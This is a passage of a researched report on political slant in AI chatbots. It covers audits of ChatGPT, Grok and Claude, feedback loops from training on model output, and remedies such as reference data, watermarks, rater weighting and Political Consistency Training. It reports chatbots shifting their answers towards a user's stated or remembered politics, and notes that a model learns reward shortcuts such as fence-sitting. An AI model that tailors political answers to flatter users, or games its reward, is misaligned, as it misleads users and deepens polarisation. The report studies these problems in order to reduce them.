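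The Spanish researchers first ran their test with data from January 2026, when ChatGPT's rate of direct recommendations was above 43%. By November it had fallen to about a third of that, while Grok's had risen by five points. The researchers saw a clear progressive bias in January, but by November the People's Party and the far-right Vox had gained ground.

Part of that shift could have come from a change in how often each chatbot made recommendations. Each assistant answered 244 questions. The number of answers with a recommendation fell from about 105 to 35 for ChatGPT and rose from about 87 to 99 for Grok. This would have moved the combined recommendations to the right even if no chatbot's preferences had changed. Ferran Lalueza, a co-author, considers Grok's stronger role significant but not the whole explanation.

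Some changes in chatbots' answers happen between releases. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) tracked 12 models for more than 100 days using over 12,000 questions. It found both gradual drift and sudden shifts, and some of the sudden shifts did not coincide with any known update.

The charts in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* show how similar the answers are to a reference text, so an abrupt change in a chart does not necessarily reflect a political shift.

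Vasilyev found three such changes in consumer chatbots within 30 days in September and October 2026. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later training cutoff than usual, and its judgements changed on exactly those days. Mistral's judgements shifted when its chat interface changed. Claude Opus 5 answered more neutrally on five days in the week before Opus 5.5 came out. Users had little or no way to notice these changes.

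The older left lean persists. In a 2026 *Washington Post* test, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers and 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's contained only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even for Arya, a model that the right-wing platform Gab describes as built on conservative principles, the share was 50%. These figures come from the original test, which had a 30-word limit, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, according to Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*.

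### Answers that follow the user's politics

Most of these tests use blank accounts, whereas ordinary users often have a chat history. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton audit in which 160 American ChatGPT users sent the same political questions from their own accounts in the last days before the midterms. Each did so twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans), with the memory setting hidden.

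With memory on, the answers moved towards the participant's side by 0.10 standard deviations on average, less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an explicit recommendation. Some individual shifts were much larger than the average. One Michigan Democrat received a balanced answer with memory off and a recommendation of the Democratic candidate with it on.

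The results are preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. The comparison may also miss part of the adaptation, because a model often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

Models also adapt when users state their politics directly. La Banca (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* that researchers at the University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 models, and all of them moved towards the user's politics. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 Nano moved most, and Llama 3.1 8B moved least. Without information about the user, 20 of the 21 models were left of the midpoint, some only slightly, and Grok 4.1 was to the right.

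Chatbots sometimes adapt differently to liberal and conservative users. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which a scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT agreed with users of every leaning, while Google's open model Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it did not adopt their views. Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. All the systems adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which suggests that restraint on abortion is a policy rather than an inability to adapt.

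The effect of this on the average slant of chat transcripts used as training data would depend on how users lean and which users the model adapts to. If 55% of users lean left, 45% lean right, and each answer moves 0.10 standard deviations towards the user, the average answer moves only 0.01 to the left (0.055 minus 0.045), but the gap between answers to left-leaning and right-leaning users widens by 0.20. If 80% of users lean left, the average moves 0.06 to the left. With the 55/45 split, if the model adapts only to right-leaning users, as Grok did on abortion, the average moves 0.045 to the right even though most users lean left.

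Each conversation also contains fewer arguments against the user's view. In such transcripts, signs of a user's politics are followed by answers that fit them, so a model fine-tuned on them could learn to adapt more strongly. Tests from a blank account might then show no drift, while the answers people receive in their own accounts grow further apart. No published experiment appears to have tested whether this fine-tuning strengthens adaptation, and the size of the effect would depend on how many such transcripts a company uses and how it filters them.

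### Grok

Several things influence Grok at once. It may be trained on public posts and users' reactions from X, and it can search the web and X when it answers. Its developer can give it standing instructions, and Elon Musk has said he wants the model to be closer to his own political views, according to Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, in the press release from Chalmers University of Technology.

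In the Convovo study, Grok's search results included posts from X in 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%. When Parikh turned search off and listed the candidates for 30 races, Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 of the 30. According to Bot Mutiny, Parikh concludes that GPT's lean is in its weights and that Grok's comes from its searches.

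The conclusion about GPT is plausible because its preference persisted without search results. The conclusion about Grok is less secure. Refusing to answer does not show that a model lacks a preference, and the test changed two things at once by removing search and adding the candidates' names. 林 reports that Grok refused all three times in 441 of the full set of 479 races under these conditions, which leaves few choices from which to judge its lean.

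Grok does not always rely on conservative sources. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced the sources five models used for information about the Senate races and found that Grok drew heavily on *The New York Times*. A model may run different searches when told to name a candidate than when asked where the candidates stand.

Web search also probably doesn't explain Grok's conservative texts in Sweden, because Bruinsma and colleagues sent plain writing requests and describe no web search. Training or instructions are more likely causes. Each of Convovo's requests to Grok included about 1,240 tokens of extra input that the researchers could not read. This input might contain political instructions, or only a description of the search tools.

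Timoneda provides the best evidence that Grok itself changed. On abortion, Grok 3 adapted to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. This fits Musk's stated aim, but it does not show what caused the change or whether the developer intended it. A different mix of posts or ratings from X could also have caused it.

### Inherited, amplified or designed

GPT-6.1 Sol's preference for Democrats has at least three possible explanations, any of which could have led to the same 1,082 answers. The model may have inherited a lean from its training text that the test's forced choices made look extreme. Training on earlier models' output or users' ratings may have amplified a smaller lean. Or OpenAI's choices in post-training may have produced the preference, deliberately or as a side effect of other aims.

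Barmettler found that leading models from different families agreed with one another on 92.3% of the questionnaire's scale, compared with 88.6% for politicians within the same Swiss party. Shared web text could explain this similarity, but so could similar instructions to raters or training on one another's answers. The Decoder suggests that Grok's left-leaning answers likely come from shared data or other chatbots' outputs. Training on other chatbots' outputs would be a feedback loop between companies, but a test of the finished model cannot distinguish it from training on shared data.

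The timing of a change is only slightly more informative. ChatGPT's recommendations fell from 43% to 14% within ten months, which looks like a decision by the company, and Víctor Gil, a co-author of the Spanish study, thinks providers clearly intend to avoid taking sides. But slant from a feedback loop would also appear in steps, because new training data affect users only when a company releases a new model. Nogueira and colleagues' finding that drift often coincided with releases is therefore consistent with either explanation. The small shift to the right that they found does not rule out a loop that pushes left, because a developer's corrections could have outweighed it.

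Researchers with access to a chatbot's training data could test how much a feedback loop contributed to its political slant. They would retrain the chatbot without the previous model's outputs and users' ratings, keep everything else the same, and compare the two versions' answers.

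## Ways of preventing and correcting the drift

A developer could break the feedback loop by training without earlier models' outputs and users' ratings. But both help make chatbots useful, and model-written text on the web is hard to recognise. Most remedies therefore aim only to weaken the loop, in the data, in the ratings or during training.

### Keeping human-written text

A developer can mix a fixed reference set of human texts into every round of training, or accumulate data so that each model trains on the original texts and everything added since. Accumulation slows the drift because each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the last. Suppose the pool starts with human texts that are 55% left-leaning. Each model then adds a batch as large as the original pool, and the batch leans ten points further left than the data that model trained on. After four rounds, the pool is 68%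 left-leaning, compared with 95% if each batch had replaced the old data. The accumulated pool still reaches 75% after ten rounds, because the developer adds no new human text to offset the slant.

Both methods limited the slant in the GPT-2 experiment, but in newer models accumulation only slowed its rise.

Keeping human text in the training data also keeps its slant. If each model exactly reproduces a mix of reference data and the previous model's output, the models gradually take on the slant of the reference data, even if it makes up only a small share of the mix. The political texts in Dolma 3 lean left by 28 points, so a developer who used it as reference data would hold the model near that level. Reference text from before chatbots became common contains little model writing, but it has no arguments about recent events, and public opinion may have changed since.

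Wei and colleagues use this dependence on the reference data to steer the loop. With enough reference data, the loop has a single end point, which a developer can set by choosing the data. Their algorithm looks for the cheapest combination of content and quantity that preserves a chosen level of variety. No formula gives the end point directly, so the algorithm uses a stricter worst-case condition. This turns the search into a series of linear programs, which computers solve quickly. They tested the algorithm on image generators and on GPT-2 trained on news.

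In the earlier example with two answers, users shown one answer from each side pick the left-leaning one 55% of the time. To steer the model to an even split, the developer would need reference data that are 47.5% left-leaning if they make up half of the data in each round, or 27.5% if they make up a tenth. The developer also has to know what users prefer, because if users turned out to have no preference, the 27.5% reference data would leave the model with only 27.5% left-leaning answers.

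### Marking model output

A watermark lets a developer find model-written text and leave it out of the training data. In one widely studied method, a program uses the preceding token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. A human text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance in fewer than one human text in 50,000. In a post of 20 tokens, the same proportion would be 13 green tokens, which could easily happen by chance.

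Removing marked text weakens the loop but does not stop a model from exaggerating the slant in its training data. In the first worked example, where the output levelled off at 75% left-leaning, removing 80% of the model-written texts would lower that share to 67%. Removing all of them would lower it only to 65%, because the model would still add ten points to the slant of the human-written data.

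Most model-written text will probably go undetected. Paraphrasing weakens a watermark, people who run open models can switch it off, and each company may hold only the key to its own watermark. If a company's chatbot writes 10% of new text and competitors' models write another 40%, removing all of its own output would lower the limit on amplification only from a factor of 2 to 1.8. Watermarks also can't identify opinions that people picked up from a chatbot and put in their own words.

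Without a watermark, a developer has to use a classifier that predicts from a text's style whether a model wrote it. If the classifier wrongly discards more human writing from one political side than from the other, it shifts the political mix of the training data.

### Rebalancing the sources

Rebalancing changes the slant of the human data. Dolma 3 has 1.77 left-leaning texts for every right-leaning one, so a developer who wants an even split can use each right-leaning text 1.77 times on average or drop about 44% of the left-leaning ones. For OLMo 3's fine-tuning set, where the ratio is 6.28, the developer would have to repeat each right-leaning text about six times or drop 84% of the left-leaning ones. Heavy repetition can narrow a model's output.

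The result depends on the classifier that labels the texts. The one Ceron and colleagues used missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones. At its error rates on news articles, Dolma's true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning texts would be 2.25. Repeating the texts labelled right-leaning 1.77 times would then balance the labels, but the resulting set would still be 59% left-leaning.

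A dataset with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning texts can also be unbalanced on every issue. If it has 500 left-leaning texts on climate and 500 right-leaning texts on immigration, it contains only one side of each debate. Balancing issue by issue avoids this but leaves fewer texts to choose from. A developer could fill the gaps with model-written text, but models tend to caricature the people they imitate, and in one study they caricatured right-leaning users more. An even split is only one possible target, and a poor one where the evidence favours one side.

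According to Phan and colleagues, David Rozado showed that light fine-tuning can shift models to arbitrary positions on the political spectrum. Rebalancing a small fine-tuning set may therefore correct the drift with little compute, but it could easily overshoot. The evidence for rebalancing a whole pre-training set is weaker, because the experiment with Chinese state media only added text at the end of pre-training and did not reweight the rest of the data.

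### Choosing and weighting raters

A company can recruit equal numbers of raters from each side or give some of its existing raters more weight. In the earlier example, left-leaning users are 55% of the total but supply 71% of the ratings. If the company counts each right-leaning user's rating twice, the weighted total matches the users' 55–45 split. Weighting makes the result slightly less precise, since 1,550 ratings weighted this way are about as informative as 1,380 equally weighted ones.

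To weight ratings by political side, the company has to know or guess its users' politics, which many people would not want it to record. Weighting also can't correct for raters who don't represent their side. If only the angriest conservatives rate answers, doubling the weight of conservative ratings doubles the influence of that group.

Even a well-chosen panel of raters may not keep the model stable. When firm partisans choose between two answers, a 51–49 split is enough to push a model trained only on their picks all the way to one side. Balanced raters therefore work best with reference data or a limit on how far training can move the model.

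Another approach is to reward answers that both sides approve of. Suppose 90% of left-leaning raters and 20% of right-leaning raters approve of a fiery left-leaning answer, while 60% and 55% approve of a more careful one. If 71% of the raters lean left, the fiery answer has the higher average approval, 70% against 59%. If each answer is instead scored by its approval in the less favourable group, the careful answer scores 55% and the fiery one 20%, however many raters each side has.

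X uses a related method to decide which Community Notes to show. Its program fits this formula to the ratings:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's position × note's position).

The program estimates the positions of raters and notes from the pattern of ratings, so raters don't have to declare a party. If one camp likes a note and the other rejects it, the product of the rater's and the note's positions accounts for the ratings, and the note's quality score stays low. A note scores highly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The method selects notes, not training data, but a developer could apply it to ratings of chatbot answers.

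Bakker and colleagues tested a version of the idea on a language model in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), which Phan and colleagues regard as the closest earlier method to their own. Participants wrote their opinions on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, and rated draft consensus statements. A reward model learned to predict each person's rating, and the system chose the draft with the highest expected approval across the group. People preferred these statements to those of a model that had only been given instructions more than 70% of the time, and to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left some members of a group out of the calculation, those members were more likely to dissent, so the choice of whose ratings to count affected the result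 even though the stated aim was agreement.

Approval from both sides is a poor test of accuracy when one side rejects the facts. If 95% of the left and 40% of the right approve of an accurate statement about the climate, while 60% of each approve of a vague one, the vague one ranks higher. The method may also favour blandness, and it provides little information about people who belong to neither side.

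Finally, a reward model can be slanted even when developers take care over raters, because it may inherit the slant of the language model it was built from. A developer should therefore test the finished reward model on matched statements from both sides, topic by topic, before using it for training.

### Restarting and limiting movement

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* suggests limiting continual post-training as a defence, since restarting each round from the original model removed most of the growth in traits. In one exception among the restarted runs with preference training, a trait grew when the datasets were large and the learning rate (the size of each training step) was constant, but the growth stopped after the second round.

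The penalty that keeps a model near its starting point can also limit the drift, depending on which model is the starting point. In the Chicago experiments with continual training, the starting point was the previous round's model, so the model could move further each round. If the developer measured the penalty from the original model instead, and users' preferences stayed the same, the slant would rise in the first round and then level off, much as it does with restarts.

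Restarting discards what the model learned in earlier rounds, including useful skills, and a tight penalty blocks improvements along with slant. Neither method removes a slant that the original model already had. Restarting also does not change the data, and the company eventually has to replace the original model with one trained on more recent web text, some of which its old models generated.

Wang, Cai and colleagues propose using reward-based rejection sampling to filter a model's output before retraining. The model generates several candidate texts, and a program keeps only those that score well enough. Whether this reduces slant depends on how the texts are scored. In their experiments, selecting text purely for quality slightly reduced the right-leaning share. A reward model that gives one side's statements higher scores, as several open ones do, would instead add its own slant in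 every round.

### Political Consistency Training

Phan and colleagues designed Political Consistency Training, a method aimed directly at political slant, and applied it to Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

They began with Wikipedia's list of about a thousand controversial issues. A language model picked out roughly 500 with a clear left–right divide in American or Western politics, and the researchers turned these into two sets of 500 requests:

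- **Requests for one side.** These ask the model to explain how good or how bad a position, policy, movement or public figure is. For each issue, a language model wrote matching requests about the left and the right.
- **Open requests.** These simply say "Tell me about" the issue. For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two sample answers in advance, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant.

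During training, Qwen wrote answers to these requests and Gemini judged them in two ways. For one-sided requests, Gemini scored helpfulness from 0 for a refusal to 5 for a direct and thoughtful answer. The training converted these scores into rewards from −4 to 2, which penalized refusals far more than half-hearted answers.

For open requests, Gemini compared the answer with the two slanted samples and placed it on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with 3 as the balanced midpoint. It also rated the answer's helpfulness from 0 to 2. The training converted both ratings into points and multiplied them:

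reward = points for balance × points for helpfulness.

| Judge's view of the slant | Broken answer | Fence-sitting answer | Helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (3) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Slight slant (2 or 4) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strong slant (1 or 5) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying the points matters because a model will learn any shortcut that raises its score. If the training added the points instead, a balanced but useless answer would score 4, the same as a helpful answer with a strong slant. With multiplication, the useless answer scores 0. A fence-sitting answer still scores 4, which is more than a helpful but strongly slanted answer gets, but only a third of the score for a balanced and helpful answer.

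The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same request and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. During training, the judge scores each of Qwen's answers separately, and consistency emerges because every answer moves towards the same standard. Answers to two matching requests are compared directly only in the test.

| Measure | Original Qwen3-14B | After training |
|---|---|---|
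| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals on Anthropic's test | 4% | 0% |

Both consistency scores are higher than those of the seven commercial models in the same comparison. Instructions alone had not achieved this with Claude. They made its rhetoric more even but its answers less helpful.

The researchers designed the main test themselves and used the same list of 38 rhetorical techniques to guide both the training judge and the sentiment test. A model that learned to avoid the listed techniques would score well even if it started using others. The judges were also language models, which may have a slant of their own. If Gemini places the midpoint too far left, or writes a cruder caricature of one side, Qwen learns to treat that error as balance. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this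 risk and suggest using samples that people write and label.

Several checks make the result more credible. GPT-5.5, not the training judge, produced the main scores. With three other judges, the sentiment score was 45% to 60%, compared with 17% to 23% for the original model. The even-handedness test came from Anthropic and used different kinds of requests.

The training also changed opinions it did not directly target. When the researchers had Qwen choose between American policy proposals, its position moved considerably towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Donald Trump at 9.7. However, another language model simulated the politicians' positions.

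The researchers trained the model only once and did not retrain it on its own answers or on users' ratings. This is the main gap for the feedback loop, because the correction could fade or persist over later rounds. If users reward slanted answers, a company would probably have to repeat the training for every new version. The test also covers only single exchanges on Western political topics, and the sentiment score is still well short of 100% after training.

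### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic has used what it calls character training since early 2024. It writes down traits it wants Claude to have, then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit them. These traits include answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and respecting traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. Claude is also meant to inform people without pushing them to change their minds. If this works, it would weaken the part of the loop in which the model shifts users' opinions.

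Anthropic repeats these aims in Claude.ai's standing instructions but warns that they are not foolproof. Businesses that build on Claude through its developer interface do not have to follow the same standards.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Phan and colleagues measured 90% for Opus 4.7 using the same public set of requests. Standing instructions may explain the gap, since Anthropic included them in its earlier tests. Anthropic has also asked three outside organisations, including the Foundation for American Innovation, to review how its models handle political conversations and free expression.

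Voting advice is a tiny part of what such training has to cover. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 250,000 conversations, 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a question about whom or what to vote for. A company could refuse every request for voting advice and still leave nearly all the political text in its transcripts unchanged.

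OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 showed about 30% less political bias than its earlier models on the company's own test. Emotionally charged left-leaning questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged right-leaning ones did. OpenAI describes the test in detail and says it also uses such evaluations to train models, but it does not explain what training produced the improvement. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it came from new data, different ratings or a reward for balance.

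OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, though most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If political topics were as common as in Anthropic's sample, the figure would correspond to just under 0.2% of political responses. That is still low, but OpenAI used its own model to judge the responses.

Both companies focus on the finished model's behaviour, and neither describes how it balances political text in pre-training or the politics of its raters. If a feedback loop keeps adding slant, this kind of correction can hide the slant in tests without stopping its growth. A later version with weaker correction could then show all the accumulated slant at once.

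### Public rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that covers language models federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and to serve as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's ban on intentional slant is poorly suited to feedback loops, which can add slant that nobody intended. Its general neutrality requirement might still cover such slant, but the order provides no way to measure neutrality.

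*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. New contracts must address both principles, and vendors must supply basic documents and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for standing instructions, training details, and the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political requests, but should avoid demanding a model's weights where possible. If a vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the White House budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the principles on to its purchasing staff in May.

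The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, then drafted a standard contract clause. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the March 2026 draft called for commercial efforts to comply, while the June draft required contractors to "ensure" compliance and named training-data selection and fine-tuning as ways slant could enter. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the draft, and the neutrality principles were among the points in dispute, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

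The final version is softer. It omits the ban on partisan judgements and most references to "unbiased AI principles", Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A day later, the Pentagon issued contract templates based on the original principles and called compliance mandatory, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

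The GSA clause requires contractors to tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases a model's bias. This requirement has little effect without an agreed test and threshold, because a vendor whose test is too small to detect a two-point shift could honestly report no change.

Supporters argue that the government should not pay for models that, in the order's words, "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). As a buyer, it can set standards for its own tools without regulating what everyone else uses, and the required documents could help outsiders compare models. The objection is that officials decide what counts as ideological, so a vendor that fears losing contracts may adjust its model to suit whichever party is in power, replacing one slant with another. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as its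 example of ideological dogma and gave no example from the right. The softer GSA wording reduces this risk, but Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that some of those who welcomed it still worry about how it will work in practice.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the main websites they copied and state whether they used data from users or text written by other models. This can show that a developer used the kinds of data that can create a feedback loop. The summary does not have to give the political mix of the data or the share written by earlier models, so it cannot show whether the loop amplifies a slant.
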